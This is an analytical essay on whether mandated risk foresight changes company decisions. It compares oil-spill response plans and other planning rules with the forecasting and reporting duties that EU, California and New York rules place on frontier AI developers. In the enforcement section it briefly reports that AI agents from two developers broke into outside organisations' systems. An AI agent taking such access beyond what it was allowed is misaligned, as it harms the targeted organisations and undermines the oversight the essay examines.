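# Does mandatory corporate foresight change decisions or produce compliance paperwork? Lessons for frontier AI developers

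## What mandated foresight is and how it is supposed to work

Mandated foresight is a legal requirement that a company examine future risks and record its findings in a forecast, scenario, plan or safety case. Governments have long imposed such requirements on oil companies, food processors, chemical plants and banks. European and Californian rules now extend them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers hope that a company forced to look ahead will act differently, but it may instead write a document that satisfies the rule without changing its decisions.

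The oil-spill response plans for the Gulf of Mexico are a well-documented case. In April 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven people. Eight weeks later, with the oil still flowing, a congressional subcommittee questioned executives of five oil companies about their plans for such a spill. According to the hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2010), committee chairman Henry Waxman said that each plan ran to more than 500 pages, that one contractor had written all five, and that four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said that the plans were 90 percent identical and that BP's plan and two of the others listed a phone number for the same long-dead expert.

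These critics were politicians at an angry hearing, so they may have exaggerated. But the senior Republican present, Joe Barton, also called the plans cookie-cutter work, though he disagreed with Waxman and Markey about the remedy. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, conceded that the walruses were "an embarrassment", as Monica Potts reported for *The American Prospect*.

BP had committed in writing to respond to a leak on the sea floor by activating its response plan and assembling a team of technical experts. ExxonMobil had made the same commitment in nearly the same words. According to the presidential commission's staff, quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), BP's only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout when the leak came was to drill a relief well, which is slow.

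### Four things a law can require

"Looking ahead" can refer to several kinds of document, so a drafter who asks for one may get another. Suppose a developer has trained an AI model, Heron, and worries that it could break into a defended company network without human help. The developer has ten practice networks for testing this.

A disclosure law requires the developer to report what it already knows, for example that Heron got into two of the ten networks in March, and which tools and how many hours of computing it used. Anyone with the test logs can check that the same day. A forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a defined date, with a probability or range attached. For example, the developer might put a 60 percent chance on having, by the end of next year, a model that gets into eight of the ten. Nobody can check that until the date arrives, and even then a single outcome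 is little evidence of whether 60 percent was the right number.

A plan is a commitment about the developer's own conduct. For example, the developer might promise that once any model gets into five networks, only vetted customers will have access to it and a team will monitor its use around the clock. The developer can keep or break that promise whether or not the forecast proves correct. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For Heron, the developer might argue that release to paying customers is acceptable because filters block requests for intrusion, hired testers spent 400 hours trying and failing to get around the filters, and staff can close an account within minutes. A reader can challenge any step. The argument also no longer holds if the setting changes, for instance if someone steals the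 model and runs it without the filters.

Real filings mix these types. The Gulf documents were called plans, but they contained disclosures (the wildlife lists), worst-case scenarios, and claims about response capacity that needed a supporting safety case but had none.

Disclosure is the hardest of the four to classify because lawmakers require it for different reasons. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, suggest sorting by purpose. If the law is meant to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and a company complies by publishing the information. If the law is meant to make managers notice and deal with a problem, disclosure is a basic planning duty, and publication alone does not show that the law worked.

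### From document to decision

A document has an effect only if a manager, an outsider or a supervisor learns something from writing or reading it and then chooses differently.

Managers may learn from doing the analysis. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, requires firms to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to adopt any. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Apparently firms had not looked for some worthwhile changes before, although these are their own reports and some would have found the projects anyway. Decision-makers can miss out on this learning when someone else does the analysis. The five oil companies hired the same outside firm, so the contractor learned most of what there was to learn from the writing. The regulator's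 own formula can have a similar effect. The Press Herald quotes an oil executive who explained a scenario by saying that federal agencies "require us to calculate using their methodologies, and that's why it's in there."

Publication relies instead on investors, insurers, customers or journalists reading the document and penalizing the company for what they find, or on the company expecting this and acting first. This requires an outsider who understands the document, has the power to penalize the company, and reads it in time. The outsiders who criticized the Gulf plans in detail did so after the blowout. BP's plan was dated 30 June 2009, and the House committee asked the companies for their plans about a week before its June 2010 hearing.

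A supervisor can also act on the document by sending it back, refusing a permit or ordering a change. This is most likely to fail when the supervisor can't judge what it receives. The federal government approved BP's oil spill response plan although it contained nothing on coping with a deepwater blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, a group representing public employees in environmental agencies. PEER inferred that no regulator had seriously read the plan.

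More staff would not necessarily have helped. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to write a hazard plan identifying each point in production where contamination could enter and how they will control it. The Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors at every plant. Yet when it examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had not completed their hazard analysis. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the on-site inspectors could tell whether a plant was following its plan but generally lacked the training in microbiology to tell whether the plan was any good.

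### Two theories of why companies write plans

The argument for mandated planning is that companies know their own processes better than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a regulator can intervene in a company's planning, its actions or its output. It can prescribe equipment or procedures, which works when firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can limit the harmful result, which works when it can measure that result easily. When neither condition holds, it can require each firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them, without dictating the measures or the outcome, an approach they call management-based regulation. Staff are also more likely to respect rules they wrote themselves. Frontier AI looks like a good fit, since methods change from one model to the next and the result that regulators most want to prevent is a disaster they cannot measure in advance.

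Their model allows for a firm that learns more from planning but does not want to act on it. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. If it plans, it learns the payoff M from carrying out the plan, which may be negative, and decides whether to go ahead. The regulator sets an expected penalty of P1 for failing to plan and P2 for planning and then doing nothing. A firm that has planned will therefore act if M > −P2. A firm will plan if the payoff it expects from the later stage, minus C, is greater than −P1.

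If M would turn out positive and the firm just hasn't looked, a duty to plan is enough, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts law. If M is negative because the benefits go mostly to other people, a firm facing only P1 will write the plan and shelve it. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, firms will neither plan nor act unless the regulator enforces both. The Gulf is plausibly an example of this case. A device for capping deepwater wells would have cost the oil companies money to develop and test, much of the benefit would have gone to fishermen and coastal towns, and there is no evidence in the record that any company expected a penalty for lacking one.

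They show with simple arithmetic that raising P2 can also make firms less willing to plan. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover something that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. If the law makes it plan anyway, it has a reason to omit its findings from the document.

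An older line of work in sociology is more pessimistic. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their formal departments, policies, programmes and procedures because society expects a properly run organisation to have them. Having these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Following them to the letter would often get in the way of the work, so organisations let their practice diverge from their formal rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. This can happen without anyone being cynical, because the structures come ready-made, like the packaged response plan that one contractor supplied to five oil companies, and a firm without them looks negligent.

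The sociologist Lee Clarke applied a similar idea to disaster planning in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examined plans for large oil spills, nuclear evacuation and civil defence in a nuclear war. Planners had little or no relevant experience of events that size, so they reasoned from smaller emergencies they knew how to handle and treated the large ones as larger versions of these. Clarke called the resulting plans "fantasy documents". Their main use was to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that the danger was under control. ExxonMobil's Gulf plan, written a decade later, fits this description fairly well. It had nine pages on removing oil and a 40-page appendix on dealing with the media, which included 13 pre-drafted press releases and special handling for questions about the company's 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill.

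These theories disagree mostly about whether oversight can be more than a formality, which can be investigated case by case. Coglianese and Lazer grant that firms may "go through the motions", and they rely on a regulator with the skill and the penalties to stop it. Meyer and Rowan give less reason to expect that to work, because in their account inspection weakens too, and "a logic of confidence and good faith" replaces it.

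One useful check is whether the documents differ. The argument for management-based regulation depends on each firm putting in what it alone knows, so companies drilling different wells ought to produce different plans. Some overlap in the Gulf was legitimate, since all five companies relied on the same spill-response contractor and the same stock of dispersant in Mississippi. That does not explain why BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips gave the same empty answer about a blowout, and on this point their plans support Meyer and Rowan and Clarke. (Shell gave the committee no contingency plan for controlling a well. According to Waxman, it said it would use the same methods that had already failed on BP's.)

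The evidence from meat plants is harder to interpret. Their hazard analyses were mostly incomplete, yet the Department of Agriculture found that salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the planning rule took effect. Paperwork alone would not reduce salmonella, but the plans may have caused little of the decline, because the department introduced limits on salmonella alongside the planning rule and only compared levels before and after.

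### The test: a changed decision

A mandate has had an effect if it changed a decision about spending, design, timing, staffing or release. This standard is demanding because it requires judging what the company would have done without the mandate, but the measures that are easier to observe are misleading.

A plan can be long, thorough and accurate about the danger without achieving what the law was meant to achieve. The five Gulf oil spill plans each ran to more than 500 pages, and the companies had not underestimated the size of a possible spill. BP stated that it could handle 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil claimed more than 150,000. At the time of the hearing, one congressman put the actual leak at around 40,000 barrels a day. BP had planned on paper for a spill several times worse than the one that happened, but it still had no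 tested means of stopping the flow quickly.

The same could happen with Heron. The developer might predict to the month when its models will defeat eight of the ten networks, then release on the date and with the safeguards it had always intended. A wrong forecast can do more good if it leads the developer to hire a security team a year early. Some forecasts prove wrong because people acted on them. Accuracy still matters, since a company that acts on bad forecasts will waste money or guard against the wrong thing, but whether forecasts are accurate is a separate question from whether anyone acted on them.

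The test has limits. A changed decision can be a worse one, as when a firm stops running tests whose results it would have to report, and an unchanged decision may be fine if the company would have taken the precaution without the mandate. A mandate can also work in part. The oil companies did hold contracts for spill-response equipment, and the planning duty may well be part of the reason. Markey told the hearing that the companies had spent $39 billion on exploration over three years, against an average of $20 million a year on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response. Those figures suggest that exploration was the higher priority, but they don't show what the companies would have spent without a duty to plan.

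After the spill, Ed Markey introduced a bill to make the companies update their response plans, which his office announced in *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (2010). But a company can update a plan without changing anything else. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill went further for the Arctic. It recommended that, before deciding whether drilling in an area is appropriate, the Interior Department make sure that the companies' response plans are adequate and that the companies have demonstrated, in the Arctic, the financial and technical capability to carry them out.

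## What AI law requires developers to predict

The European Union, California and New York all have rules for frontier developers. Only the European rules call for a dated forecast, through a code that companies sign voluntarily. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to summarise assessments of their existing models. Under either state's rules, Heron's developer would have to summarise its test results and describe its safeguards, but it would not have to give its estimate of a 60 percent chance of a stronger model by the end of next year.

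### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning the risks from the most advanced models. The Act leaves the method largely open, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

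A company that has not signed the Code must still obey the Act, but it can choose how to show compliance and need not include a forecast. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states at the start of its safety chapter that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### The date of the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 of that chapter requires every signatory to write a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the company defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria, unless the risk is one the Code specifies in an appendix. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest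 tier any of its existing models has reached.

Suppose Heron's developer sets its tiers at two, five and eight practice networks. Heron got into two, so the developer must estimate when it will have a model that gets into five. It can give a range, such as 8 to 14 months, or a probability distribution, such as 20 percent within six months, 50 percent within a year and 80 percent within two years. Either way, it must justify the estimate and state its assumptions, such as that its computing budget will triple, and its uncertainties, such as whether real networks are harder to get into than practice ones.

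The developer forecasts when it will have such a model, not when it will release it, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff has still reached the tier. The company also has some control over what it forecasts, because it sets the tiers. If Heron's developer had put its second tier at nine networks, it could honestly have given a later date. Measure 1.1 sets no time horizon and doesn't limit how wide a range can be. "Between three months and six years" would fit the permitted format, although the developer would still have to justify it.

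The timing is better than for the Gulf plans, which outsiders examined only after the blowout. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Once customers are using the model, the signatory must also use its best efforts to collect information relevant to the timeline estimates.

### Reviews, scenarios and trends

Measure 1.3 adds a shorter outlook. The company must review its framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is or will soon be inadequate. The review must take into account how the company expects to develop, sell and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also list any times the company broke its own framework, explain why, and include a plan for fixing the problem if it could recur. The measure doesn't require probabilities, so a company could meet the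 outlook requirement with a few paragraphs about its product plans.

The duty to write scenarios is looser. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and leaves their number and detail to the company. The company must build on these scenarios when it models the risk, then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Trend forecasts are optional. Measure 3.1 requires companies to gather background information and lists forecasting trends, such as those in computing use and algorithmic efficiency, as one of eight example methods. A company that relied on literature reviews and expert interviews would presumably comply without forecasting any trend.

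Before they put a model on the market, signatories must also file a risk report, which the Code calls a Model Report. It must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how its later models may differ in capability and behaviour, and what new safeguards it plans for them. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold. For Heron, one such condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way around the filters, which would give the developer grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6. The duty to list these conditions gets less attention than the timeline estimate, but it may be more useful, because an official can check whether a listed condition has occurred and knows what the company must do next.

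### How an estimate could change a decision

The Code makes it somewhat harder for a developer to file a plan and carry on as before, as BP could when it filed its response plan and kept drilling. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. Measure 6.1 requires the company to decide which attackers its security should stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

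The developer also has to state in the framework, in general terms, which safeguards each tier would need. If Heron's developer expects to reach five networks in 8 to 14 months, and has written that this tier needs round-the-clock monitoring, an official can ask whether the monitoring team will exist in eight months. But the official would have to think of the question, because Measure 1.1 does not require the developer to say when the safeguards will be ready, and Measure 4.2 doesn't mention the timeline estimates. The company also decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

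Samwald and colleagues give the accuracy of past assessments a small role. A company must leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and they suggest that it consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among other uncertainties. A developer whose models had twice reached a tier earlier than it predicted would have reason to widen its margin the third time. The measure does not require anyone to compile a record of how accurate past assessments were.

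### Who sees the estimate

Companies must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, their complete, unredacted framework and any update to it within five business days of approving it internally. They must send the risk report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company can have up to 15 more business days for the report if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it files an interim report. The duty to send documents does not expressly cover the yearly framework review, but companies have to keep track of their key risk decisions and produce the information on request.

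The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a risk report must include the main results of the assessment and the safeguards. The measure doesn't specify what a summary of the framework must include, so a company can apparently leave out its timeline estimates. If it does, investors, customers and journalists could not penalise it for a complacent estimate, and only the AI Office could apply outside pressure.

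Recital (d) of the chapter further protects companies by providing that information they give the AI Office about "future developments and future business activities" will "be understood as subject to change". EU confidentiality rules also apply to what they submit. There is good reason to allow for changes, because a company that expected trouble over every altered plan would put very little in writing. The wording is broad enough to cover timeline estimates as well as product plans, so the AI Office would find it hard to treat a missed date as a breach in itself. Companies must still revise outdated estimates, because Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep the framework's contents up to date and to attach a dated log of what they changed and why. After a few years, the AI Office should therefore hold a series of estimates from each company that it could compare with events.

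### A proposal to pool forecasts

The Code allows companies to draw on joint aggregate forecasts and surveys. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where the signatories meet the AI Office, discussed pooling anonymised forecasts twice a year. CADE's summary of the meeting on 17 July, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, does not mention this exercise, so it may not have gone beyond discussion.

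Pooling forecasts would probably make companies more candid, since no one could trace an alarming date to the company that gave it, but it would also hide the earliest date, which a supervisor most needs to know. Suppose five developers expect to reach their next cyberattack tier in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 30 months. A supervisor who saw only the median, 12 months, would not know that one developer needs its safeguards ready in six. Each company also defines its own tiers, so the five dates would refer to five different events unless the companies first agreed on a common one. Neither problem matters much if the pooled figure supplements the individual estimates. The text supports that reading, because a company "may take into account" joint forecasts when it makes its own estimate, which still concerns its own models.

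The July meeting did discuss a related issue, the "marginal-risk" clauses in some frameworks. These address the case where a company considers advancing its own models' capabilities because a competitor may be deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses make a company's promise about safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do, which the company's timeline for its own models does not cover.

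### California: publish, summarise and keep your word

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

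A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The word "foreseeable" means that a developer has to look ahead to some extent when it assesses risk. But SB 53 does not require a developer to say when it expects to cross a threshold or how likely that is. Heron's developer would have to publish its approach to thresholds and a summary of its tests on Heron, but would not have to mention Heron's successor.

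The closest thing to an early warning in SB 53 is a summary that a developer must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. It covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. A company may use a model internally well before selling it, so officials could learn of risks early from these summaries. However, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and SB 53 does not specify what the office should do with them. The office must review reports of safety incidents, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries.

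Penalties reach $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the state penalises both failing to plan and failing to act on the plan. But the developer writes the plan, so it can lower its risk of breaking it by promising less.

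A developer that volunteered a forecast would face little legal risk if the forecast proved wrong, because the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

### New York: the same duties with a stronger office

New York weakened its RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The signed version required a yearly independent audit and prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and the amended version of March 2026 contains neither provision. Those provisions were the most likely to change a decision directly, because the audit would have brought in an outside checker and the prohibition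 could have blocked a release. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), follows SB 53 closely and likewise requires no dated forecast. A few differences favour the regulator. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services to be funded by an assessment on large developers, may pass the summaries to other government bodies.

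The office can also write rules, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. That power seems broad enough to require forecasts without a new statute, though a developer might well challenge such a rule in court. In May, state senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the amendment, proposed minimum standards for developers' frameworks in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026).

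| Law | What a developer must predict | Over what period | Who reads it | What follows from a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: safety framework | When it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached | No set period | AI Office in full; the public may see a summary | No set penalty for error; the company must keep the estimate up to date |
| EU Code: yearly framework review | How it expects to develop, sell and use its models | 12 months | The company; the AI Office can request information on key decisions | The company updates its framework |
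| EU Code: risk report | Planned development, likely changes in later models, and conditions that would undermine the safety argument | Six months for planned development; otherwise no set period | AI Office in full; the public may see a summary | The company updates the report if a named condition occurs |
| California SB 53 | Nothing with a date | None | The public reads the framework and transparency report; the Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries | Nothing, if a voluntary forecast was honest and reasonable; up to $1 million if it was materially misleading |
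| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing with a date | None | As in California, but a Department of Financial Services office gets the summaries | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |

### Enforcement as of December 2026

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, far more than either state can impose for one violation. Because the fine is for breaching the Act, the AI Office would presumably have to argue that a missing or careless forecast showed a failure to assess systemic risk.

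So far the AI Office has mostly held discussions with companies and asked them for information. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about OpenAI's agents said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

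In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects the requests to two incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had reportedly found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not mention timeline estimates.

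It is unclear whether the office could judge an estimate. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure channel that may help, through which people who work with AI developers can report violations. For example, an employee could use it to report that the filed date was a year later than the one in the company's internal planning documents.

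From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General must publish yearly reports, which will cover safety incidents and whistleblower reports but not the quarterly risk summaries. New York's act is not yet in force. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked on 10 November 2026, still listed 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

The federal government has tried to displace both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Cooley advises developers that both laws stand until Congress or the courts act. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Neither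 state requires a dated forecast, so a federal override would end the state requirements for published frameworks and confidential summaries but would not affect the only forecasting duty, which is European.

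## Measuring whether a disclosure rule changed behaviour

It is too early to measure whether the Code's forecasts change what developers do. Researchers have had much longer to study rules that make companies report on carbon emissions, fossil-fuel investments and mine safety. Some of these rules seem to have changed behaviour, with estimates of the change ranging from 8 to 39 percent. But they mostly made companies publish things they could already count, and there is very little evidence about rules that require a forecast.

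### Comparing covered and uncovered companies

Suppose a law makes some investment funds report on climate risk. Afterwards their average carbon intensity, meaning the emissions per dollar of revenue of the companies they own, falls from 100 to 85. Over the same period, the average for funds outside the law falls from 100 to 92, so the law can't be credited with the whole 15-point drop. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 8-point fall in the uncovered funds from the 15-point fall in the covered ones, giving an estimated effect of a 7-point fall.

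This assumes that without the law, the covered funds would also have fallen by 8, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. It can fail in several ways:

- The covered funds may have been on a different path already. If their clients were pressing them to sell coal shares, and they would have reached 88 without any law, then the law's effect was only 3.
- The uncovered funds may have reacted to the law as well. If 5 of their 8 points came from copying the covered funds, the background trend was only 3, and the law's effect on the covered funds was 12.
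- Something else may have hit only the covered funds at the same time, such as a new tax.

Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the law. This helps show whether they were already diverging, but not whether one group copied the other or whether a tax introduced around the same time affected the results.

### Investors in France and New Zealand

The largest estimate comes from France. From January 2016, Article 173 of its energy transition law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report each year on their exposure to climate risk and their efforts to limit climate change. The duty was "comply or explain", and investors could choose their own methods.

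Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, tracked who held 15,523 shares and bonds of fossil-fuel companies from late 2013 to September 2019. They compared the French investors covered by the law with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area. Once the law applied, the covered investors cut their holdings by 39 percent relative to the comparison group, or about €28 billion.

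Using both comparisons rules out causes that would have affected all of French finance, such as a tax change that made everyone sell oil shares, or insurers across Europe, such as a general loss of interest in coal, because the French banks or the German insurers would have sold too. It doesn't rule out something that affected French insurers and funds but not French banks. For example, the Paris climate conference took place in December 2015, a month before the law took effect, and campaigners may have pressed asset managers harder than banks. In a plain-language summary, Nguyen and Mésonnier write that the two groups' holdings broadly converged before the law and diverged notably afterwards. Such a sharp change when the law took effect is good evidence that the law mattered, though a steady gap beforehand would have made the evidence better. *Effects of mandatory climate-related information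 disclosure on mutual funds* (Gajewski and Tran Dieu, 2025), a second difference-in-differences study, also found that French funds reduced their relative carbon footprints more after the law.

Article 173 probably changed investors' decisions. It is less clear whether it helped the climate, because when an insurer sells an oil company's bond, somebody else buys it and the company can keep drilling. The covered investors also cut their exposure to issuers outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as their exposure to issuers inside it.

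New Zealand's mandate is broader and the results are weaker. A 2021 law required about 170 large companies, banks, insurers and fund managers to report on climate risk, including their emissions, scenario analysis and expected financial impacts, for financial years starting in 2023 or later. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) compares funds whose managers had to report with funds whose managers did not. Relative to the other funds, the covered funds' carbon intensity rose after the law passed (coefficient +0.121) and fell after reporting began (−0.129). If fund managers had been preparing for the mandate, their portfolios should have become cleaner after the law passed, or at least no dirtier. Gehricke and colleagues call the results "somewhat mixed".

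Gehricke then led the official evaluation, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Aotearoa New Zealand Climate Related Disclosure Framework* (Gehricke, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which had better data. It traced each fund's holdings, including those held through other funds, and calculated carbon intensity from the underlying companies. The apparent effect disappeared, as the covered funds' intensity fell by 8.75 less than that of the uncovered funds after reporting began, a difference that was not statistically significant. Intensity across the whole market fell by 32.64, against an average of about 140. The covered funds did shift towards companies with better environmental ratings, but only by about one point on a score that averaged 56.

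Gehricke and colleagues took the market-wide fall as a sign that the mandate was changing investment across the country. They could be right, since uncovered funds may have copied the covered ones. The method would then understate the mandate's effect. But New Zealand funds mostly own foreign companies, and those companies may have become cleaner. The study compared funds only within New Zealand, so it can't separate the two explanations.

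Among the reporting companies, the evaluation found no link between how fully a company reported and its emissions intensity the following year. This may be too early a test, because replacing a boiler or a fleet takes longer than writing a report. The reports did improve. In their 2025 paper, Gehricke and colleagues used a language model to check each report against 58 required items. The average report covered 25 percent of them when reporting was voluntary and 64 percent in the first mandatory year. Coverage rose most in the governance section, from 27 percent to 96 percent. That section is the easiest to write and covers matters such as which board committee is responsible. Coverage in the metrics and targets section rose from 21 percent to 46 percent.

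In 2025, 44 companies surveyed for the evaluation rated the mandate's effect on their internal decisions and strategies at 5.3 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on disclosure practices higher (6.7) and its effect on adaptation measures, such as stronger infrastructure, lower (3.7). These ratings are opinions from people who mostly work on the reports. In interviews, many organisations said their disclosures remained "parallel to, rather than embedded within, corporate strategy".

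### Emissions and injuries

Since 2013, British listed companies have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tests the effect of this rule. The data were unusually good because power stations, steel mills and other large sites in Europe already had to report verified emissions to a public register under the EU's carbon market. Downar and colleagues matched each site to its ultimate owner and added up each company's emissions from 2009 to 2018. This gave them figures measured the same way before and after the rule, for British companies and for listed companies in other EU countries.

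British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues put it at 14 to 18 percent, depending on the specification, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 percent from the same rule. The cuts may also have had other causes. The 2013 regulations also required broader environmental reporting, and British power producers paid a sector-specific charge on their emissions, which gave them a separate reason to cut.

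The British result is surprising because the information was already public. Anyone willing to trace each site to its owner could have worked out a company's total. The rule put one number per company in a document that investors read, and Downar and colleagues think this acted as a "pillory".

American mines provide a similar case. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. A conference version of the study reported that injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11 percent. Woody's *Academics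 Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version covering 151 SEC-registered owners, in which injuries fell by 13 percent.

Christensen and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that productivity declined. This makes the result more believable, because a company that had merely relabelled its accidents would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

The evidence from the United States is more mixed. Large emitters there have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions since around 2010. According to Gehricke and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bauckloh and co-authors found that the affected companies lowered their emissions intensity but not their total emissions. A company that still emits 100 tonnes after its sales grow from $100 million to $125 million has cut its intensity by 20 percent without reducing its emissions. Downar and colleagues cite a study of the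 same programme, by Tomar, that found a significant reduction in emissions. The two studies used different data, and it would be unwise to choose between them based on their conclusions.

### Disclosure without substance

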